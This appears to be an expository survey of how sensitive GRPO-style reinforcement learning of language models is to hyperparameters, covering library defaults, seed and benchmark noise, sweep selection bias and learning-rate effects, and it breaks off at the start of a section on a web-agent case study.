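# Hyperparameter sensitivity in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, and whether fixed settings transfer

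## How the training works and which settings must be chosen

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. RLVR descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, marks the attempts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain the change in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* by noting that people are slow to label the long responses that reasoning produces, whereas a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code.

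A run also depends on hyperparameters, which are numbers someone must choose beforehand because the training does not learn them. They include the learning rate (how far one update moves the weights), the number of problems and attempts in a batch, the maximum response length, and several controls on how widely the model explores. In practice, the main concerns are how much the result changes when one of these numbers changes, and whether a value that worked for one model and task will work for the next.

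Searching for good values takes a lot of computing time because every trial is a training run. Even the small demonstration in *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, takes about a day on eight GPUs to train a model of half a billion parameters. Testing every combination of three values for each of six settings would take 729 such runs. Zhou and colleagues report that the post-training of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, took about 147,000 GPU-hours. The alternative is to copy values from a library or a published recipe, though they may not suit the new run.

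### One training step

Much of the open work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Each GRPO step first samples prompts from the training set. The current model, or policy, then writes n complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. The number n is the group size (many papers write G), and the total batch, B, is the number of prompts multiplied by n. With 128 prompts and n = 8, B is 1,024.

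The four settings introduced so far are the number of prompts, the group size, the sampling temperature and the limit on response length. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The length limit stops generation after a fixed number of tokens, even if the model has not reached an answer.

Next the program compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A response that ran into the length limit before stating an answer normally earns 0, like any other failure. TRL has a switch that leaves such truncated responses out of the update, but it is off by default. (The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned reward model. RLVR keeps the rest of the algorithm and puts a checking program in that model's place.)

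A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem it is what the model nearly always gets, and on a hard one it is a rare find. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) deals with this through a critic, a second network that estimates how well the policy can expect to do. That network is typically about as large as the policy, as Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out, so it takes up a great deal of memory. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of the group as the expected score. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $R_i$, is

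$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Code that divides by n − 1 in the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.) If a fraction p of the group is correct, the advantages are $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct rollouts and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones. A lone correct answer among eight therefore gets an advantage of +2.65, and a lone mistake gets −2.65.

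If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, that reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that eight failures therefore provide no more training signal than eight successes. How often all the rewards in a group match depends on n. If the model solves a problem one time in four, they match in 62.5% of groups of 2 but only 10% of groups of 8. If it solves a problem one time in fifty, 85% of groups of 8 contain no usable signal, against 27% of groups of 64. Some trainers discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, follows DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect response.

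In the last step, the trainer updates the model's weights. It may split the batch into mini-batches and make a separate update for each. For each update, it computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that most improves the objective, and shortens it if its length exceeds a cap (gradient clipping). An optimizer, usually AdamW, then turns the gradient into a change of weights, scaled by the learning rate. The updated model then generates rollouts for new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

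Splitting the batch into mini-batches makes the data slightly off-policy for later updates. With four mini-batches, the model has already changed three times since it generated the rollouts when it receives the fourth update. The objective needs a correction for this.

### The objective

The quantity that GRPO maximizes, in the form that *DeepSeekMath* gave it, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

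where

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $q$ is a prompt, $o_i$ is the $i$-th of its n rollouts, $|o_i|$ is that rollout's length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups. The advantage $A_i$, from the worked example, is the same for every token of a rollout, so a correct answer reinforces the mistakes made on the way to it along with the useful steps.

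In the formula, π denotes a model's probability for a token, and its subscript identifies the snapshot of the model. $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, partway through the update. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts, at most a few updates earlier. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which appears in $D_{i,t}$, is a frozen reference copy, usually of the model from which training started.

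The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more likely a token has become since the model sampled it, with 1 meaning no change. The setting ε determines the clipping range, which limits how much a change in the ratio can raise the token's term in the sum. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. For a token from a correct rollout with advantage +1.73, the term rises as the token becomes more probable, until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that ratio, the term stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 and the token contributes no gradient. For a token from a wrong rollout, the term similarly stops changing once the ratio falls to 0.8.

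The minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided. Suppose an update has made a wrong rollout's token 50% more likely. The unclipped term (1.5 × −0.58 = −0.87) is then smaller than the clipped one (1.2 × −0.58 = −0.70), so the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient still pushes the token's probability back down.

Because the range is relative, a common token's probability can change much more in absolute terms than a rare one's. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it reaches the bound, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO therefore sets the lower and upper bounds separately, using $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. Hugging Face reports that the DAPO paper recommends 0.28 for $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$.

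When the trainer makes a single update per batch of rollouts, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect for any positive ε. Shao and colleagues used a single update per batch.

The remaining term penalizes drift. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

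$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

with both probabilities taken for the token $o_{i,t}$ in its context. It is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. If training has doubled a token's probability relative to the reference, $D_{i,t}$ is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. The coefficient β sets the price. At the 0.04 of *DeepSeekMath* this token costs 0.0077, and at 0.001, a common later value, it costs 0.0002. With β = 0 the penalty disappears and the trainer need not hold the reference copy in memory. Some trainers also add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the next-token probabilities spread out, with a coefficient of its own.

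How the formula averages over tokens is also a choice, although it does not look like a hyperparameter. The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages over each response separately, so a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response, and long wrong answers are penalized less per token. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant and also drops the standard deviation from the advantage, which would turn the +1.73 and −0.58 of the worked example into +0.75 and −0.25. A learning rate chosen under one of these conventions therefore acts on gradients of a different size under another, although the optimizer's rescaling absorbs part of the difference.

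### What two libraries supply

Most people who run this training use an existing library instead of writing the loop themselves. Two widely used open-source libraries are TRL and veRL. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, the release announcement of March 2026, lists GRPO among the stable trainers. The company decides which trainers get that status by weighing how much maintenance each one needs against how much it is used. The TRL column below follows the development documentation from around version 1.6. The veRL column follows veRL's *Config Explanation*, last updated in October 2026, and its longer Chinese-language list of parameters, *训练配置参数与指标说明*.

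| Setting | Where it enters | TRL default | veRL default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | drawing prompts | 8 responses per GPU | 1,024 prompts in all |
| Rollouts per prompt (n) | generation | 8 | 1 |
| Response limit | generation | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Temperature | generation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Advantage | scoring | GRPO, scaled by group standard deviation | GAE, which needs a critic |
| Updates per batch | update | 1 | 4 (mini-batches of 256 prompts) |
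| Clipping range (ε) | objective | 0.2 both ways | 0.2 both ways |
| KL penalty (β) | objective | 0 | off; 0.001 if switched on |
| Entropy bonus | objective | no such setting | 0 |
| Averaging of the loss | objective | by token | by token |
| Learning rate | update | 1e-6, linear decay | 1e-6, constant |
| Gradient clipping | update | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight decay | update | 0 | 0.01 |

Both columns list a learning rate of 1e-6. *DeepSeekMath* used the same rate to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with 64 rollouts per prompt, a batch of 1,024, a limit of 1,024 tokens and β = 0.04. Of these five values, the learning rate is the only one that both libraries still supply.

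TRL and veRL share a default learning rate of 1e-6 and a clipping range of 0.2, but these values have different effects in the two libraries. On eight GPUs, TRL's defaults give 64 responses per update, from 8 prompts. A veRL user who raises n, the number of responses per prompt, to 8 and keeps the other defaults gets 8,192 responses per step, split into four updates of 2,048. The same learning rate therefore applies to a gradient averaged over 64 responses in TRL and over 2,048 in veRL. TRL's batch size also depends on the hardware, so moving a script from eight GPUs to sixteen doubles the batch unless the user adjusts the settings. Clipping has no effect under TRL's defaults because TRL makes only one update per batch, while in veRL it starts to take effect at the second mini-batch.

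veRL's bare defaults do not run GRPO at all. veRL's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the library's guide to the algorithm, tells users to set n above 1, change the advantage estimator from GAE (generalized advantage estimation, the critic-based method) to GRPO, and switch the KL penalty on. Hugging Face leaves the penalty off, citing several studies that found it inessential. Someone who follows each library's advice faithfully will end up optimizing two different objectives.

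In practice, people mix inherited and chosen values. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a complete veRL configuration that uses the library's values for learning rate, clipping range, temperature and weight decay. The batch is 256 prompts in mini-batches of 64, n is 8, the entropy bonus is 0.001, and the KL penalty is off. The response limit is 2,560 tokens for the Qwen2.5-Math models and 6,144 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which also uses half the batch size. Chen and colleagues report gains of 5.8% to 111.6% for their search method over a "VeRL Recipe" with 3 rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001, so those gains are not measured against the bare defaults either. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which follows a public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, uses a learning rate of 4e-5, forty times TRL's default,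 with 16 rollouts and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

"We used the default settings" is an incomplete description of a run. It usually means that the researchers kept the default learning rate and clipping range but chose the batch size, group size and response length limit themselves.

### Three meanings of "tuning-free"

When a run with copied settings succeeds, it is tempting to conclude that the settings do not matter. That conclusion mixes up several claims. To separate them, write $f_m(h)$ for the final score when setting $h$ trains model-and-task pair $m$. Someone who calls a method tuning-free could mean any of the following:

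1. Insensitivity: for a given $m$, the score $f_m(h)$ hardly changes as $h$ moves over a sensible range.
2. A shared optimum: there is one value $h^*$ that comes close to the best achievable score for every $m$.
3. A shared adequate value: there is one value $h^*$ that clears some bar for every $m$, such as the score of a published competitor.

A setting is insensitive if changing it over some range barely affects the score on one model and one task, which involves no transfer. Transfer can mean either that the same value scores best across models and tasks or that it scores well enough on all of them. If the score is flat over the same range for every model, the models trivially share an optimum, because any value in that range will do. But a shared optimum doesn't imply insensitivity. Every model could peak sharply at a learning rate of 1e-6 and collapse at 5e-6. The value would then transfer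 perfectly, but a careless change to it would still ruin the run.

Suppose two models each reach 60% on a benchmark with copied settings, and the best earlier result was 55%. The copied settings are adequate for both models. But nobody has tried other values, so the best possible score might be 61% on one model and 75% on the other, and halving the learning rate might give 59% or 20%. The same uncertainty applies to any fixed recipe that works at the first attempt, including JustRL, which trained two small models with one set of values. Its success supports the claim that those values are adequate for those two models, but doesn't show how close they are to the best values or how much changing them would affect the score.

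Testing whether results are insensitive to a setting requires a sweep, meaning several runs on the same model that differ only in that setting. Showing that models share an optimal value requires a sweep on every model compared, so direct evidence takes a lot of compute. Showing that one value is adequate for all of them requires only one run per model, but the evidence has to include the runs that failed. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) complains that the published record is by construction the small fraction of runs that worked. If a recipe failed on a third model and nobody reported it, the recipe will look more portable in the literature than it is.

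Zhou and colleagues call the best group size "universal", based on a mathematical analysis and some experiments. They find that it does not depend on the training budget or the number of iterations, but that it does depend on the training data and the model's architecture. A group size tuned in short runs should therefore remain right for a long run on the same model and data, which would save a good deal of compute, but the theorem does not justify using that group size for a different model.

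## How sensitivity is measured, and how much of it is noise

Suppose a run with a learning rate of 1e-6 scores 51% on a benchmark and a run with 2e-6 scores 49%. The gap may come from the learning rate or from chance, because two runs with identical settings rarely end at the same score. To attribute the gap to the learning rate, an experimenter has to repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance, and tune each option equally thoroughly. The experimenter also has to choose between the options using questions that are not in the final test, and train long enough for the ranking of the options to stabilize.

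Reinforcement learning had this problem long before it was applied to language models. Henderson and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, 2018) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated robot, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2021) argued that comparisons based on a few runs should report intervals instead of single scores. Rawat (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, 2026) still lists sensitivity to hyperparameters and initialization among the weaknesses of these methods.

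### How far identical runs drift apart

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. *WinDOM* (2026) uses TRL to train a model to locate items on a computer screen. The seed determines which 8,000 training prompts are selected from a larger pool, what order they appear in, and how rollouts are sampled. All three runs started from the same weights, but their final accuracies differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test.

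*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports mathematics results for three GRPO runs that differ only in their seed. Each score is a percentage, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

| Run | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | Olympiad | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.46 | 22.92 | 69.69 | 87.20 | 52.92 | 42.12 | 50.22 |
| 2 | 24.17 | 22.71 | 69.06 | 87.74 | 53.06 | 44.23 | 50.16 |
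| 3 | 24.58 | 21.25 | 68.28 | 87.09 | 53.23 | 42.56 | 49.50 |
| Highest minus lowest | 2.29 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 2.11 | 0.72 |

The average over six tests varies much less between runs than most of the individual test scores do. Its standard deviation is 0.40 points, so two single runs would have to differ by about 1.1 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.40) for chance to be an unlikely explanation. On AIME24, the standard deviation is 1.2 points and the threshold is about 3.4. These thresholds are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.40 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5.

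Other three-seed experiments give similar figures. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.46 points for GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 on a 7-billion one, averaged over six mathematics tests. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.5 and 0.7 over five tests. Its method, designed to shorten responses, scored 69.0% on the larger model against 68.7% for GRPO, a difference well within the variation between seeds. In the same runs it shortened responses from an average of 9,256 tokens to 6,753, with standard deviations of about 1,000.

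Noise of about half a point therefore seems typical for an average over several mathematics tests, but some experiments are much noisier. Three GRPO runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains language agents, gave 64 ± 6%, 73 ± 5% and 72 ± 12% on its three measures. One seed scored near the top on all three, and the paper reports the mean instead of that seed's scores.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) interpreted effects on their model's score before measuring how much it varied between seeds. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, using supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, and built five new training sets to try to raise the score. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect they had been interpreting was smaller than that 7.7-point range. If they had tried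 only the first and third seeds, they would have seen a difference of 0.2 points and concluded that the training was very stable.

They also give a formula for the number of seeds that each setting needs:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true difference the experiment should have a 90% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. With their σ of 4.4, detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40 seeds per setting. With the σ of 0.40 from the GRPO table, detecting a one-point difference takes four seeds per setting. On AIME24 alone, where σ is 1.2, detecting a one-point difference takes 31 seeds per setting, which is more than almost anyone can run.

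Running both methods on the same seeds can reduce the noise in a comparison. *The Illusion of Diversity* compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, on three shared seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, VEPO's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of 0.17. If the paired runs had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been about 0.76. Seeds that raised one method's score evidently raised the other's too, so subtracting one score from the other removed most of the variation between seeds.

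### Noise in the test itself

Even a finished model's score varies from one evaluation run to the next. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition and the most common test in this literature, has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, the largest on AIME and on AMC, which has 40 problems. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs for tests of this size.

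Much of the progress reported at the time shrank when measured that way. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 28.7 ± 4.8% on AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning. Open-RS1, the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, scored 28.9 ± 6.0%, although its developers had reported strong gains. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting point, scored 37.0 ± 6.6% and was the only such model that improved robustly across the tests. The gains were clearer for models that had not already learned from another model's reasoning. Three training methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a 500-problem test, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%.

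If one pass through AIME has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the average of 16 passes has a standard deviation of 4.8 / √16 = 1.2 points. The scatter between the three training runs on AIME24 in the GRPO table above is also 1.2 points, so the sampling of answers alone could account for it.

More answers per problem reduce this noise, but they cannot make 30 problems representative of mathematics. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two components:

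$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

A test score has prediction variance, because the model can answer the same question differently each time, and data variance, because the test is only a sample of the questions that could have been used. With one answer per question, a model that is right 30% of the time has a total standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 8.4 points on the 30-question AIME. Averaging over several answers per question reduces only the prediction variance. A training curve drawn from one test can therefore look smooth and still mislead, because every point uses the same questions.

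Comparing two models question by question reduces data noise, since similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to stand out from noise if their scores are treated as independent. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points. Wang also finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so sampling more answers per question can improve a sweep. This takes far less compute than extra training runs, though it does not replace them.

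Both options also need to be evaluated on the same hardware and with the same settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated one model on five computing clusters, and its AIME score varied by up to 8 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that even under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, a reasoning model's answers can change with the number of GPUs, their version and the evaluation batch size. A small rounding difference can change an early token, which can then change everything after it.

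### The best of many runs

Noise is most misleading when someone picks the best result from a sweep. Suppose 16 combinations of settings each have a true score of 50%, and results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of 16 normally distributed results is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring combination should score about 52.6%. Its expected score with a new seed is still 50%. The sweep appears to have found a better configuration and a sensitivity of several points, but neither exists.

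The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between methods. A new method tuned over 16 configurations would score 2.6 points higher than an equally good baseline that ran once. Giving the baseline three attempts would reduce that lead by 1.3 points. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) gives each method it reproduces three tuning runs, chooses between them on held-out validation data and matches the compute. Plain GRPO also gets matched compute, but it uses the learning rate and sampling settings of the paper's own method, so it might do better with settings tuned for it.

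An experimenter who picks the learning rate with the best AIME score and then reports that score counts luck as improvement. Choosing the learning rate on one set of problems and reporting the score on a held-out set removes the luck that comes from the questions and sampled answers. Some luck from the training run itself can remain, and detecting it requires training again with new seeds.

Choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, is also a selection. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), one GRPO run peaked at 55.3% at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower. A second run, which differed only in its seed, peaked at 53.6% at the last step. The first run therefore scores higher than the second when their best checkpoints are compared, but lower when their last ones are.

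A single seed can exaggerate an effect even if nobody chose it for that reason. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, tested a modified GRPO on 90 AIME problems, using a score that summarizes success over 1 to 256 attempts per problem. The modified version beat GRPO by 2.86 points in the main runs, which used seed 42, but by 1.90 and 0.63 points with two other seeds. The mean gain is 1.80 points with a standard error of 0.65, and with only three pairs of runs, a conventional 95% confidence interval includes zero. Plain GRPO's score ranged from 37.58 to 39.89 across the seeds.

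### Rankings that reverse with more training

A short sweep favours settings that learn quickly, which need not be those that end highest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two properties by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B and C_mid describe efficiency.

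Two invented runs both start at R₀ = 0.2. The fast one has A = 0.52, B = 2 and C_mid = 1,000. The slow one has A = 0.61, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 2,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the fast run leads by 0.36 to 0.31. The curves cross just before 4,000 hours, and by 16,000 the slow run leads by 0.59 to 0.52. An experimenter who stopped at 3,000 hours would have chosen the setting that ends up worse, and running more seeds would have increased their confidence in that choice.

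To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues test the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, sampling 16 answers to each. They usually discard data from the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise too irregularly. On a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit to the data up to 50,000 predicted an asymptote of 0.645, and the curve leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a perfect score of 1.0 from the same data.

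Khatri and colleagues estimated the noise in A by training their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times. The fitted values varied by at most ±0.015, so they treated two asymptotes as equal if they differed by no more than 0.02. They were more careful than researchers in most studies, but the margin is somewhat tight, because two runs that each deviate by 0.015 in opposite directions would differ by 0.03 with no change of settings. All three runs also used a recipe designed for stability, so results from less stable configurations may vary more. They give no general margin for B, because its uncertainty depends on A.

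Few groups can train for thousands of GPU-hours per setting, so smaller studies have to judge settings from the early part of the training curve. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) screened 50 candidate reward functions with 500 GRPO steps each. Changing the seed preserved the broad order (the large combinations of rewards beat a small one, which beat the basic reward) but changed the order among the five large combinations. The learning-rate sweep in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* ended at step 80, before the lowest rate had converged, so it doesn't show how that rate's final score would compare with the others.

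Short runs also hide failures, because a setting that looks safe for 500 steps may collapse at step 600. *Two Clocks* (2026), a study of how batch size affects learning and collapse, treats the length of a run that finishes without collapsing as a lower bound on the point of failure.

### One setting at a time

Most sweeps change one setting and hold the others fixed. With six settings and three values each, that takes 13 runs instead of 729. The saving comes at a price when settings interact, as in this invented example of final scores:

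| Learning rate | Batch of 128 prompts | Batch of 512 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 50 | 47 |
| 2e-6 | 48 | 54 |

Someone who starts at the top left and changes one setting at a time finds that a larger batch and a higher learning rate each hurt. They therefore keep the original values and never try the combination that scores 54.

Learning rate and batch size interact. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) doubled the batch from 128 prompts to 256. At an unchanged learning rate of 1e-6, the model learned more slowly per sample. With the learning rate multiplied by √2, the learning curve stayed close to that of the smaller batch. Someone who varied only the batch size would have attributed the slowdown entirely to the larger batch, when it was partly due to a poorly matched learning rate.

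Interactions between hyperparameters can also determine whether a run collapses. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which a constant learning rate was stable with large batches. In its own experiments with a batch size of 64, a constant rate made every method collapse immediately, and warming the rate up and then decaying it prevented the collapse.

The apparent importance of a setting can also depend on the starting configuration. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, the asymptote of their baseline rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far outside the error margin. When they removed the same change from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the asymptote stayed within the margin. Testing only the finished recipe would have made the change look optional, even though it looked like one of the most important choices when tested on the baseline. They kept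 it, partly because it helped again on a larger model.

A full grid usually takes too much compute, but a joint sweep of the two settings most likely to interact is feasible. Crossing three learning rates with three batch sizes takes nine runs, or 27 with three seeds per combination.

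## The learning rate

In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by its gradient times the learning rate, η, so a larger gradient means a larger step. RLVR runs almost always use Adam or its close variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so the step size depends mostly on η.

### From learning rate to weight change

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: $\hat m$, of recent gradients, and $\hat v$, of their squares. The update is

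$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\delta}$$

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 0.001 and the weight moves by η. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, both would grow by the same factor and the weight would still move by η. The step gets shorter when the gradient keeps changing sign, because opposite gradients cancel in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, take η as the usual upper size of a step and 10η as the worst case under PyTorch's default averaging constants.

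These steps are small compared with the weights. At a learning rate of 1e-6, a weight of 0.02 changes by 2.5% after 500 successive updates in the same direction.

Because Adam cancels the overall size of the gradient, a weak training signal doesn't make the steps smaller. If only a quarter of the groups in each batch contain both right and wrong answers, the average gradient is much smaller than if all of them did, but Adam scales it back up, along with its noise. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* for its multi-turn reinforcement learning service recommends a lower learning rate or more steps when rewards are sparse, which is consistent with this explanation.

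The same cancellation makes some changes to the objective matter less than expected. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with four ways of normalizing the advantage and the loss. The four methods give gradients of different sizes, but at the same learning rate their final accuracies, averaged over two seeds, ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%.

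### Too low and too high

In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates a fixed set of responses, a low learning rate mostly slows training. A high learning rate can do more lasting damage in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning because the model generates its own training data, so an update that harms the model also harms the next batch of rollouts. If those rollouts all fail, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer provides a signal for correcting the model.

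Hou's learning-rate sweep contains both kinds of error. Each run lasted 80 steps and used the same seed.

| Learning rate | Accuracy at step 80 | Course of the run | Entropy at step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-6 | 45.4% | still rising | 0.516 |
| 1e-5 | 52.6% | best of the three | 0.143 |
| 3e-5 | 37.2% | peaked at 47.8% at step 30 | not given |

At 3e-5 the model learned quickly and then lost ten points, a drop that would not have appeared in a run stopped at step 30. At 3e-6 its entropy was still high, meaning that it spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Hou suggests that entropy identifies an under-trained run before accuracy does. The 15-point gap between the two higher rates is far larger than the differences between seeds in the same study, which were at most 1.8 points for any one normalization method.

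### The peak rate and the schedule

To compare the learning rate with other settings, Chen, Xiao and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on GSM8K, varying one setting at a time. They kept the rest at the values of their "VeRL Recipe", which uses a constant learning rate of 1e-6. They searched learning rates from 5e-8 to 1e-5.

The learning rate had the largest effect of all the settings. Most of the others also produced clear differences, though the KL coefficient did not. Accuracy rose as the learning rate increased to 1e-6 and fell beyond it. This peak matches the library's default, but it comes from a model trained with the recipe's other values, and changing those could move it.

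Chen, Xiao and colleagues found that learning rates of 2e-6 and 5e-6 gave better results with a cosine schedule, which raises the rate at the start and then lowers it along a cosine curve, than with a constant one. They attribute this to finer adjustments near the end of training, where a constant rate may overshoot. A simpler possible explanation is that the cosine schedule lowers the average rate. A rate that falls along a cosine curve from its peak to zero averages half the peak, so a peak of 2e-6 gives about the same average as the constant rate of 1e-6 that worked best. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a cosine run that peaks at 5e-6 with a constant run at 2.5e-6.

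TRL and veRL both default to a learning rate of 1e-6, but only TRL lowers it linearly to zero, so TRL's average rate over a whole run is half of veRL's.

Verma counts the learning-rate schedule and the clipping range among the most sensitive settings and lists staying at the peak rate as a cause of failure. The best time to lower the rate may differ between runs, however. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, average response length could triple within a few steps before training became unstable. It proposes a schedule that uses this surge as a warning sign. The decay period is 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, and the learning rate halves once per period until it reaches 10% of its starting value. Copying the resulting step counts to a model whose responses lengthen earlier would lower the rate too late.

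Chen, Xiao and colleagues also searched for settings on small models and applied them to larger ones in the same family. The settings that mattered most, the learning rate and the clipping range, transferred less well than the KL coefficient. In some failed cases, learning rates above 5e-6 looked promising on the small model but seemed to cause overfitting on the large one. This limits the benefit of searching on small models, which saves the most when it finds the right value for a sensitive setting.

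### A web agent that a doubled rate breaks

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to further train a model that already did its job fairly well. The model was Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads text and images and had learned through supervised training to operate simple web pages. The tasks came from MiniWoB, a benchmark of small exercises in clicking, typing and selecting.

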